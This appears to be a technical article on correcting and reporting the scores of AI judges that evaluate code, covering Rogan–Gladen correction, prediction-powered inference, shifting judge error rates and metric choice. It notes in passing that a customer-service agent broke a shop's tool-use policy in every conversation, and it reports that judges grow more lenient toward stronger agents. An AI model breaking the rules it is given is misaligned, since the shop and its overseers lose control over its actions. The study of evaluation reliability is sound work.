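**Which items to label.** If 90% of the code is correct, an error in the specificity affects the corrected score far more than an equal error in the sensitivity, so it makes sense to label more correct programs. Lee and colleagues first label a pilot sample of, for example, 10 items of each kind. They then divide the remaining labels so that the ratio of faulty to correct items is about:

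- [(1 − *A*)/*A*] × √[(1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*)]

When the example judge accepts 84% of the code, this ratio is 0.33, which means 50 faulty and 150 correct programs out of 200. This split reduces the margin of error to 8.4 points, compared with 9.7 for an equal split. The rule is an approximation for accurate judges. The best split here would be 29 faulty and 171 correct programs, but it would only reduce the margin to 8.2 points.

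A team doesn't know which programs are faulty until it labels them, but it could pick from a benchmark whose tests have already separated the faulty programs from the correct ones. Planting faults in correct code would be easier, but artificial bugs could make the estimated sensitivity too high.

**Results on human preferences.** Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. They estimated each model's win rate, treated people's choices as the truth, and used 10% of the comparisons as the calibration set. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction removed most of the bias for all six models tested. But the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

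They also checked how often the corrected scores put all six models in the right order. The order could change because they estimated the judge's error rates separately for each model:

| Judge | Share of comparisons used for calibration | Right order, raw scores | Right order, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
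| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores were already good enough to rank the models, so with few labels the correction added more noise than it removed bias.

A team with 200 labels could skip the judge and report the share of correct programs among them. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than this, assuming that the judge can score unlimited items for free. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition requires a J above 0.71 when half of the code is correct, and above 0.86 when 90% is. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences. Among the judges of code, the best hardware reviewers and Claude Opus 4.5 on completions had a J above 0.9, which exceeds both thresholds, while the judges of GitHub patches were far below them.

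### Weak and silent judges

Because the variance is divided by J², the margin of error grows quickly as a judge gets closer to guessing. The table assumes that half of the code is correct, that sensitivity and specificity are equal, and that the team has 1,000 verdicts to correct and 100 labels of each kind:

| J | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% margin of error, in points | ±6 | ±11 | ±18 | ±37 | ±76 |

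At a J of 0.1, the interval includes every possible score. The formula divides by zero when J is exactly 0, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the results of such a test contain no information about how common the cases are.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case close to this limit. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B's reasoning on biology questions led to the correct answer, with a J of only 0.09. Gemma's true score was 77%, and the judge's raw score was 70%. With about 240 labels for Gemma's own answers, the 95% interval for the corrected score ran from 0% to 100%.

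A judge that flags nothing causes a different problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic check on its conversations flagged none of 100, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In terms of faults, the Rogan–Gladen formula is:

- base rate = (flagged share + *c* − 1)/J

If a judge that is better than guessing flags nothing, the corrected fault rate is zero or negative, and no choice of sensitivity can make it right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without human data, a score of zero from such a check cannot put any limit on the true fault rate.

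That conclusion is right for this check but too strong as a general rule. If a judge caught 20% of faulty conversations, and 23 of the 100 were faulty, it would have less than a 1% chance of flagging none. So if a judge with a known sensitivity flags nothing, that is evidence that faults are rare. The check in the study flagged nothing because it reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. An AI judge scored the conversations and often described suspected bugs in its notes, but its scores had no effect on the check. The check's sensitivity to these faults was practically zero, so there was nothing to correct.

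Even when a judge with low sensitivity flags some items, the corrected fault rate depends heavily on its specificity. Suppose it flags 10% of all items and catches 20% of the faulty ones. If it never flags correct items, the true fault rate is 50%. If it flags 5% of them, the rate is 33%. If it flags 10% of them, the rate is 0%, because false alarms alone would account for all the flags. Zhang and colleagues had not measured specificity, so they present their corrected rates of 29% to 56% only as an illustration.

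### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI), which starts with the estimate from the labelled items and uses the judge only to improve it. Suppose a team has 1,200 programs, picks 200 at random and labels them. It finds that 120 (60%) are correct, while the judge accepts 132 (66%), so the judge's score on the labelled programs is 6 percentage points too high. If the judge accepts 67% of the other 1,000, PPI subtracts the same 6 points and estimates that 61% of the programs are correct, without needing to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

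Another way to write this is to start from the 60% and add the difference between the judge's two scores, 67% − 66%. Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction has the same form, but with a different weight on that difference:

- estimate = share of labelled code that is correct + weight × (*A* on the unlabelled code − *A* on the labelled code)

With a weight of 0, the estimate does not use the judge. PPI uses a weight of 1, and Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J. PPI++, the tuned variant of PPI, uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

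In this example, the judge's sensitivity is 0.7 and its specificity is 0.9. An accepted program has an 82% chance of being correct, and a rejected one has an 18% chance. Each extra acceptance therefore raises the expected number of correct programs by only about 0.64, so a weight of 1 is too high. The best weight is even lower, 0.53, because the score on the unlabelled programs also varies by chance. The Rogan–Gladen weight of 1.67 is about three times as high and magnifies the chance differences between the two samples.

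The following table compares the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for 200 random labels and 1,000 further verdicts when 60% of the code is correct. It uses the large-sample formulas and the error rates reported for each judge:

| Method | Claude Haiku 5.5, hardware (J = 0.95) | Example judge (J = 0.60) | GPT-6 Sol, patches (J = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
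| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.9 | ±9.9 | ±18.1 |
| PPI | ±3.7 | ±6.5 | ±8.1 |
| Tuned PPI | ±3.4 | ±5.6 | ±6.4 |

Only tuned PPI is at least as precise as the labels alone in every column. As the judge gets weaker, the best weight approaches 0 and the estimate approaches the one from the labels alone. A weak judge therefore adds very little precision. GPT-6 Sol's 1,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 28 extra labels, while Claude Haiku 5.5's add about as much as 600.

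Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds in general for large samples. If the labelled items are a random sample and the judge is imperfect but better than guessing, tuned PPI is the most precise of the three, followed by PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. In their simulations, when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about 10 times as wide as those of tuned PPI.

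Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes as labels, or 41 to 49 per pair of models. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for tuned PPI, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. By the usual formula, the labels alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have added nothing. The judges' estimated J values were between 0.14 and 0.46.

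When labels are scarce, it may be worth accepting a small bias for a more stable estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the fault rate and the judge's two error rates together, but limits the error rates to a plausible range based on the labelled data. On tasks such as estimating how often a model writes unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods like tuned PPI. Splitting the items by the judge's confidence and treating each group separately brought the reduction to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels.

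### When the labelled code has a different mix

PPI's advantage depends on the random sample. Suppose the team instead reuses an old calibration set in which half of the programs are correct, so the example judge accepts 60% of them. The new code is better, with 90% correct, and the judge accepts 84%. The difference between the two scores is 24 points, and the methods give very different answers:

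| Method | Weight | Estimate (true score 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 50% |
| Tuned PPI | 0.52 | 62.5% |
| PPI | 1 | 74% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 90% |

The 24 points are now a real difference in quality that the judge has compressed by a factor of J, and only a weight of 1/J restores it. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that varied the share of correct items in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. PPI became biased whenever that share differed from the share in the scored items, but Rogan–Gladen did not.

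PPI, tuned or not, requires a calibration set that is representative of the code being scored, which random sampling ensures. Rogan–Gladen works with any mix of faulty and correct code in the calibration set, but the judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity on that set as on the code being scored. This may not hold when the two sets of code come from different generators.

Labelling some of the new code is often better than correcting the judge's score with error rates from old labels. With the example judge, 200 old labels, split equally between faulty and correct programs, give the corrected score a margin of error of about 10 points. Labelling 100 randomly chosen new programs and ignoring the judge gives a margin of about 6 points. But with a judge as good as Claude Haiku 5.5 was on hardware, the old labels give a margin of about 3 points, and matching that would take more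 than 300 new labels.

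## Do error rates measured on one code generator hold for the next?

Error rates measured on one code generator often don't hold for the next. When Li tested three AI judges on patches from 35 coding agents, the judges accepted a larger share of the faulty patches from better agents, even on the same tasks. Correcting a new agent's score with error rates measured on its predecessor made the average error about five times as large. Changes in error rates distort corrected scores most when the judge has a low Youden's index (J). Some change is acceptable when J is high, but a team can only confirm that the change is small by labelling some of the new generator's code.

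### The spectrum effect

In medicine, a test's sensitivity depends on the mix of cases among the patients tested. A scan that finds nearly every advanced tumour may miss most small ones, so its sensitivity will be high on a ward full of advanced cases and low in a screening programme. Specificity varies too, because people with a different illness are more likely to get a false positive than healthy volunteers are. Li traces this problem, called the spectrum effect, to Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) on "spectrum and bias" in evaluating diagnostic tests, and to Leeflang and colleagues (2013) on how both rates vary with the prevalence of a disease.

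Code generators differ in the same way. Suppose a judge catches 90% of obvious faults and 30% of subtle ones, and a new generator makes far fewer obvious faults than the old one but nearly as many subtle ones. For 1,000 changes from each, the invented figures are:

| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 160 | 15 |
| Subtle faults | 40 | 35 |
| Faults the judge catches | 156 | 24 |
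| Faults the judge misses | 44 | 26 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 48% |

The judge's overall sensitivity falls by 30 percentage points, even though it catches each kind of fault at the same rate as before. The new generator makes a quarter as many faults as the old one, but the number that get past the judge is still more than half what it was. The judge's overall sensitivity is therefore an average that depends on how often a generator makes each kind of fault.

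### Better agents, higher false acceptance

The 35 agents in Li's main experiment all used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model run commands, and differed mostly in which model they used. The share of the 250 tasks that each agent solved ranged from 20% to 78%.

A strong agent fails mainly on hard tasks, so its overall false acceptance rate could be high just because patches for hard tasks are difficult to judge. To remove this effect, Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same task, then averaged the differences. Li did the same for correct patches. The table shows the rank correlation between the results and the share of tasks each agent solved, which ranges from −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other to 1 when they match exactly.

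| Judge | False acceptance across the 35 agents | Correlation of ability with false acceptance, same tasks | Correlation of ability with J, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.5% to 95% | 0.83 | −0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.5% to 90% | 0.76 | −0.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2% to 69% | 0.87 | −0.74 |

The mean correlation with false acceptance is 0.82. On the same tasks, the better half of the agents had false acceptance rates 21 to 26 points higher than the other half, depending on the judge.

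The judges also accepted more of the correct patches from better agents, but this rate rose more slowly than the rate for incorrect patches, so J fell. To some extent, the judges behaved as if they had become more lenient, because better agents' patches looked better whether or not they worked. The judges also became worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones.

Li checked two other explanations. Some agents submitted empty patches, which are easy to reject, but excluding them lowered the mean correlation only to 0.78. The tests might also have wrongly failed more patches from the better agents, so that the judges were right to accept them. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of failed patches that most judges had accepted, the share it labeled correct was uncorrelated with the agent's ability (−0.003). GPT-5.5 may, however, make the same errors as the judges.

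### Eight more agents

After seeing these results, Li repeated the analysis on eight agents built with OpenHands, a different program for running coding agents. They solved between 50% and 73% of the tasks. Ability had a mean correlation of 0.94 with false acceptance and −0.94 with J. Of the 40,320 possible ways to assign the eight solve rates to the agents, 4 gave a correlation with false acceptance at least as strong as the observed one. Leaving out any one agent hardly changed the result.

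The follow-up shows that the pattern is not peculiar to mini-SWE-agent, but it used the same 250 tasks and three judges. The eight agents also differed in their models, release dates and computing budgets, so Li presents the result as an association, not proof that greater agent ability causes judges to err. In both experiments the judges saw only the problem report and the patch, and judges that can run the code may behave differently.

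The most likely cause is that better agents remove their obvious faults and leave subtle ones. Iyengar's analysis of short Python tasks supports this, because the original tests accepted far more of GPT-4o's faulty solutions than of a weak model's. Tidy code doesn't affect test results, so the stronger model's faults must have been harder to expose. The agents' closing messages cannot be the cause, because the judges in the main experiment did not see them.

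A generator's habits can also change a judge's error rates. Li had GPT-6 Sol judge customer-service conversations in which an AI agent had to change a shop's database. Judged by the final state of the database, GPT-4o succeeded 9 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-6 Sol rated it 18 points higher. Under the shop's policy, agents were not allowed to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol cited it in 32% of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations, but in none of those for rejecting GPT-4o's. The judge's specificity changed because the two agents differed in a habit that the database check did not measure.

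### A prediction that failed

Li had also predicted that judges would accept a failed patch more often if many other agents had solved the same task. The idea came from AgentRewardBench, a set of recorded attempts by web-browsing agents, where judges accepted 12% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved and 23% to 26% of failures on the other tasks. Perhaps failures on solvable tasks were near misses that looked like successes.

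On the coding tasks, the reverse happened. The fitted false acceptance rate was 38 to 48 points lower on tasks that all the other agents had solved than on tasks that none had. After allowing for differences between agents and between projects, the gap was still 20 to 24 points.

This helps explain why the overall false acceptance rates vary so widely between agents. A strong agent fails mostly on tasks that few others solve. Judges accept more faulty patches from every agent on those tasks, and the strong agent's own patches are also more convincing. Some of those tasks may have bad tests that reject valid fixes, which would make the judges look worse than they are. The reversal also means that a team can't assume a pattern found with web agents will hold for code.

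### Correcting with the old generator's rates

Suppose a team measures a judge's error rates on one version of an agent and uses them to correct the next version's score with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Let *s*, *c* and J be the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index on the old version, and let *T* be the true share of correct code from the new one. On the new version, the false acceptance rate is higher by *a* and the specificity is higher by *g*. The judge then accepts a share of the new code equal to:

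- *A* = (1 − *s*) + J·*T* + *D*, where *D* = *gT* + *a*(1 − *T*)

*D* is the extra acceptance caused by the change in error rates. The correction subtracts 1 − *s* and divides by J, which leaves:

- corrected score = *T* + *D*/J

So the correction divides this differential error, *D*, by J. GPT-6 Sol, for example, has a J of 0.38. If 60% of the new version's patches are correct and the false acceptance rate rises by 7.5 points, *D* is 3 points, and the corrected score is too high by 3/0.38, or about 8 points.

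The uncorrected score can be more accurate by chance. If 55% of the old version's patches were correct, the true improvement is 5 points. Raw scores multiply real differences by J, which shrinks this to 1.9 points, but the extra acceptance adds 3 points back, for a raw improvement of 4.9 points. The corrected improvement is 13 points, because dividing by J undoes the shrinkage but also magnifies the extra acceptance. When judges are more lenient towards better agents, the two errors in the raw comparison tend to cancel.

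Li measured the effect on 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. With three judges, this gave 60 comparisons:

| Judge | Average error in the measured improvement, raw scores | Average error, corrected with the old version's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |
| All three | 3.8 points | 19.5 points |

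The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of them, it produced a score below 0% or above 100%, which Li replaced with 0% or 100% respectively. The size of the error fits the formula, since the change in error rates added an average of 6.8 points to the new version's raw score, and dividing that by a J of about a third gives roughly 20 points.

Some of the increase would have occurred even with stable error rates, because dividing by a small J also magnifies chance variation. When Li simulated judges whose error rates did not depend on the agent, the correction made their average error 1.5 to 1.7 times as large, compared with 5.2 times for the real judges.

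A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better. The correction raised its average error from 3.5 to 5.2 points. Its J may have been higher or its error rates steadier, but the published figures don't show which. Li reports this judge separately because an outage left it with verdicts on only 87% of the patches.

Raw scores can also show an improvement where the tests show none. For a change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a high-effort version, the share of tasks solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 9.6 points according to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts, with a 95% interval from 3 to 16. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests did not confirm. The raw scores still ranked the 35 agents fairly well, so they are more useful for sorting agents of very different quality than for deciding whether to release an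 upgrade.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

Lee and colleagues report that the same correction is robust to "distribution shift", which seems to contradict Li's results. The results differ because Lee and colleagues allow the share of correct items to change but assume that the judge's error rates on correct and on incorrect items stay the same. Under that assumption, *D* is zero and the correction works for any share of correct items. Their simulation drew every verdict from the same two error rates, so it did not test what happens when those rates change.

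Lee and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt throughout. This is not enough, because error rates also depend on the items being judged. The same judge with the same prompt can miss more faults when they are harder to see. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the assumption can fail, for example if the length or style of the answers affects the judge differently in the two datasets.

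Fiedler studied a similar shortcut, in which an evaluator compares two models using one set of error rates for both. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when judging those from Qwen 2.5 7B. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. In one such comparison, the corrected estimate favored the less accurate model with high confidence. On mathematics questions, where each judge's J was more similar for the two models, the estimates were more reliable.

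Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a clear warning, but a difference of zero does not make sharing safe. Suppose a judge becomes more lenient with a new generator, so that its false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 50% and its specificity from 78% to 88%. J is still 0.38, but the judge now accepts 10 percentage points more of the code, and the corrected score will be too high by 10/0.38, or 26 points. This is a realistic danger because Li found that both rates rise with an agent's ability, so a team should compare the two rates separately.

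### Planted bugs and surface features

Error rates can also be measured on planted bugs, since planting bugs takes less work than finding real ones. The calibration set then comes, in effect, from a different generator, a program that changes one operator or value at a time. Mahmud compared real and planted bugs in the same hardware designs, and reviewers missed 5.6% of the real bugs but only 1.8% of the planted ones. Ten of the 12 reviewers missed a larger share of the real bugs. Both conditions used the same correct modules, and the reviewers rejected almost the same share of them (22% and 21%).

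Using the planted-bug rates distorts the estimate of how many faults escape much more than it distorts the corrected score. If half of the modules are faulty, the corrected score is only about 2.5 points too high, because these reviewers had an average J of more than 0.7. If 20% of the modules are faulty, the estimated share of accepted modules that contain a fault is 0.6% using the planted-bug rates and 1.7% using the real-bug rates.

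Generators also differ in variable names, comments, formatting and other features that are unrelated to correctness but can push a judge's verdict either way. A generator that writes reassuring comments could therefore get more of its code accepted, whether faulty or correct, which is the case where J stays the same and the correction fails badly.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports that GPT-4-turbo rejected some harmless rewrites of functions it had already accepted, and that GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 46% of such rewrites in Java. Some of these rejections may well reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than the rewrites, because the researchers did not resubmit the unchanged functions for comparison. When Li resubmitted 100 unchanged patches, each judge changed its verdict on 9% to 14% of them, though those were different judges and different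 code.

### Do judges favour their own code?

The same experiment is often cited for the idea that judges favour code written by AI models, and perhaps their own code most of all. Crupi and colleagues calculated a "bias coefficient" for each pair of judge and code generator. It is the share of the generator's code that the judge accepts minus the share that passes the tests. For Java, GPT-4-turbo's coefficients for code from the eight models ranged from 0.19 to 0.41, but its coefficient for human-written code was −0.47. The other judges all had positive or zero coefficients for the models' code and negative ones for human-written code.

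This does not show that judges undervalue human-written code. With *T* again as the share of correct code, the coefficient equals:

- (1 − *s*)(1 − *T*) − (1 − *c*)*T*

The coefficient therefore depends on how much of the code is correct, even if the judge treats all authors alike. A judge that accepts 50% of faulty code and rejects 20% of correct code would have a coefficient of 0.36 for a generator that is right 20% of the time, −0.06 for one that is right 80% of the time, and −0.20 for one that is always right. The human-written solutions were all correct because the researchers had dropped every problem whose human solution failed its tests. The coefficient for human code could not be positive because there was no faulty human code for a judge to overrate.

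A fairer comparison uses only correct code. For human-written code, the coefficient is the false rejection rate with a minus sign, so GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the correct human-written methods. It rejected 28% of all correct Java methods, including the human-written ones, so its rate for correct model-written methods must be lower. The published figures imply about 20%. The gap is therefore still large, although the coefficient exaggerates it.

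It is unclear whether authorship causes the remaining gap. The human solutions cover all 184 Java problems, while the correct model-written ones cover only problems that a model could solve, which are presumably also easier to judge. Human developers may also have relied more on other parts of their projects, which the judge couldn't see. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. They could test this by comparing false rejections only on problems that both a human and a model solved.

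There is some evidence that GPT-4-turbo favoured its own code. Its coefficient was 0.41 for its own methods and averaged 0.26 for the other seven models' methods. Differences in the share of correct code probably don't explain this, because a stronger generator should have a lower coefficient if the error rates stay the same. The spectrum effect could explain it, since GPT-4-turbo's faults may have been subtler. However, the other four judges that performed reasonably well averaged 0.29 for both GPT-4-turbo's code and the other models' code. Crupi and colleagues found the preference statistically significant but classed its size as negligible, and the other judges showed no such preference.

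Li's results for web-browsing agents are also mixed. With the task and outcome held fixed, one Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's 7.9 points less often. Three of 14 such comparisons were statistically significant, and those three did not all show favouritism. A judge's preference for its own model family seems a smaller and less consistent problem than its leniency towards stronger agents.

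### What fresh labels cost

The most direct remedy is a paired audit, which requires no assumption about the judge's error rates. The team picks tasks at random, runs both versions of the agent on each, and labels both results with tests or expert review. The team can add the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks using tuned prediction-powered inference, but this helps very little when the judge is weak. In Li's simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions was 14.9 points wide with the labels alone and 14.2 with the judge's verdicts added.

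One reason is that two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ can show which version is better, and the judges were worse at telling success from failure on those tasks.

Confirming a small improvement takes many labels. Suppose the two versions get different results on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference on future tasks, a team needs 778 labelled pairs, or 1,556 labels. Judges like those in the coding experiment would reduce this to about 743 pairs. Testing both versions on the same tasks saves much more. With separate tasks for each version and success rates of 60% and 65%, the team would need about 1,470 tasks per version. If the team cares only about a fixed benchmark of 300 tasks, 217 pairs are enough.

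Another remedy is to measure the judge's error rates separately for different kinds of code. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the scores for short and long answers separately and then combining them. This works if the groups capture whatever changes between generators. But grouping tasks by difficulty would not have been enough in Li's experiment, where the false acceptance rate rose with the generator's ability even within the same task. Measuring each group separately also requires more labels. If 100 faulty and 100 correct programs give an acceptable estimate for one group, four groups need 800 labels, and the team has to repeat the work for each new generator.

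For a judge that accepts 40% of faulty patches, checking whether the old error rates still hold takes more labels than estimating the share of correct patches without the judge. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the false acceptance rate has risen from 40% to 50%, a team needs about 385 faulty patches from each version of the code generator. If 40% of the new version's patches are faulty, the team would have to label about 960 patches to find that many. With labels for about 370 randomly chosen patches, it could estimate the share of correct patches to within 5 points without using the judge.

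Other shortcuts don't replace these labels either. Some teams regularly give the judge a fixed set of labelled examples to see whether its verdicts have changed. This can detect an update to the judge, but not new kinds of fault from a new code generator, because the examples stay the same. Signals from inside the judge that might show which verdicts to distrust were also unreliable in a test by Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* They had two open models judge their own code and tested several signals, including the model's confidence in its verdict and patterns in its internal activations. None reliably predicted whether a verdict was right when the researchers moved from one benchmark to another.

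Old error rates are safer to reuse when J is high. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a J of 0.95 on hardware modules, so a differential error of 3 points would become only 3.2 points after correction. A better generator could still lower J itself, but a small audit can detect a large fall. If the judge's false acceptance rate rose from 3.5% to 20%, for example, a team that labelled 50 faulty modules from the new generator would expect to find that the judge had accepted about ten of them instead of about two.

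## What should a report on an AI judge contain?

A report on an AI judge should give the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each code generator, with an interval around each error rate, and explain how the researchers established the truth. No single number can replace these, although Youden's index, J, is reasonable for choosing among judges used only to compare models. Medicine has had a checklist for such studies since 2003, and most of it applies to code. Two published judge studies follow much of it, but neither includes a reason for its sample size or an estimate of how common faults would be in practice.

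### Four judges on the same code

Suppose four judges read the same 10,000 changes, of which 200 (2%) are faulty. The figures are invented, and the areas under the ROC curve (AUC) assume the equal-spread model:

| | Approves everything | Lenient | Middling | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0% | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 99% | 90% | 80% |
| Missed faults | 200 | 120 | 40 | 20 |
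| False alarms | 0 | 98 | 980 | 1,960 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 97.8% | 89.8% | 80.2% |
| F1, fault positive | 0 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| F1, correct code positive | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 69.5% | 85% | 85% |
| J | 0 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AUC | Unknown | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

**Accuracy** is highest for the judge that never flags anything, because 98% of the changes are correct.

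**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It leaves out true negatives, so it depends on which class counts as positive. The judge that approves everything has an F1 of 0 if faulty code is the positive class and close to 1 if correct code is the positive class.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects accuracy for chance. It equals (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is the accuracy the judge would reach by flagging the same share of changes at random. The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0, but kappa changes with the base rate. The middling judge's kappa is 0.70 when half of the code is faulty, 0.65 at a base rate of 20% and 0.21 at 2%. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports a kappa of 0.21 for GPT-4-turbo on Java. With the same error rates and a base rate of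 2%, GPT-4-turbo's kappa would be 0.03.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges as J does, and neither measure changes with the base rate. Both give the middling and strict judges the same score, although the strict one raises twice as many false alarms. Both also weigh the two error rates equally, which at a base rate of 2% means treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that considers a miss less than 11 times as bad would do better with the lenient judge than with the middling one, even though the lenient judge has a much lower J.

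**AUC** is the same for the last three judges because they differ only in their thresholds. It shows how well a judge could do at some threshold, but a team that deploys the lenient judge at its current threshold will miss 60% of the faults. The AUC of a judge that approves everything can't be inferred from its verdicts, since its underlying scores might still rank the code well.

### Picking the better of two programs

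In some benchmarks, the judge sees two programs and must pick the correct one. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models this way in *CodeJudgeBench*, using 4,260 pairs covering code generation, code repair and test writing. For code generation, they sampled several solutions to each competition problem and paired one that passed all the tests with one that failed. They discarded problems where every solution passed or every solution failed.

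Accuracy on such pairs is closely related to the other measures. Suppose someone draws a faulty and a correct program at random and picks between them using only the judge's separate yes-or-no verdicts, tossing a coin when these agree. With *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity, the chance of picking correctly is:

- *sc* + ½[*s*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)*c*] = (*s* + *c*)/2

This is balanced accuracy. If the judge gives each program a graded score instead, the chance of picking correctly is the AUC.

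A judge that sees both programs together can do better still, because it can compare them line by line. On the hardware modules in RTLReviewBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the correct module in both presentation orders for 97% of the pairs, but it rejected 13% of the correct modules when it saw them alone. Mahmud found that GPT-4.1 got 40% of pairs right with separate verdicts and 62% with side-by-side comparison, where a pair counted only if the judge got it right in both orders. A reader who saw only the 62% could not tell that GPT-4.1 rejects 59% of correct modules.

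The order in which the judge sees the two programs also matters. Jiang and colleagues found that swapping them could change accuracy substantially, and in Mahmud's test Llama 3.3 70B changed its pick on 20 of 114 pairs, usually favouring whichever module came first. Accuracy at picking between two programs is the right measure for a judge that will choose between attempts, provided the report gives results for both orders. It is a poor guide to how well a judge will approve or reject a single change, where both error rates matter and there is no correct alternative to compare with.

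### The best case for a single number

Anyone choosing among ten judges needs a way to rank them, and the two error rates often give different rankings. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for J in one common situation, when the judge's verdicts are used to compare how often models do something, such as break a safety rule. They reason that if the judge's error rates are stable, the difference it measures between two models is the real difference multiplied by J. They recommend reporting balanced accuracy rather than J because its scale is more familiar.

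They tested this in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of the models 75% of the time, compared with 71% for F1 averaged over both classes, 68% for accuracy and 62% for ordinary F1. However, they drew each judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate independently from between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, and rejecting those is easier than choosing between two decent judges.

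Their own worked examples are less clear-cut than they suggest. If error rates really are the same for every model, any judge with a J above 0 will rank the models correctly given enough items. A better judge only reduces the number of items needed, and that number depends on random noise as well as on J. With *f* for the share of items the judge flags, it is roughly proportional to:

- *f*(1 − *f*)/*J*²

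Collot and colleagues give an example in which 20% of the items break a rule. Judge A has a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 97.5%, and Judge B has 20% and 100%. They call A the better judge because its J is 0.225 against 0.20. But A flags 7% of the items and B only 4%, so by this formula A needs about a third more items to detect the same small difference between two models. In their other example, the judges have J values of 0.61 and 0.49 and need almost the same number of items.

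A high J also helps when the judge's error rates vary between models. Li shows that the judge can rank two versions of an agent in the wrong order only if the change in its error rates shifts the share it accepts by more than J times the real difference between the versions. If the real difference is 5 points, a shift of 2 points is enough when J is 0.38, but the shift must be more than 4.75 points when J is 0.95.

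Collot and colleagues state two main assumptions, that error rates are stable across the models being compared and that both classes matter equally. The first did not hold for the coding agents in Li's experiment. Collot and colleagues also advise readers to look at the separate error rates before choosing a judge for high-stakes work. J is therefore a sensible way to shortlist judges for a leaderboard, but a team choosing a judge to approve code should rank the candidates by expected loss at its own base rate.

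### How many faulty items are enough?

Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of the 114 faulty modules. If its true false acceptance rate were 3.2%, the chance of missing none would be 0.968^114, or about 2.5%. The exact 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper end is 3.2%.

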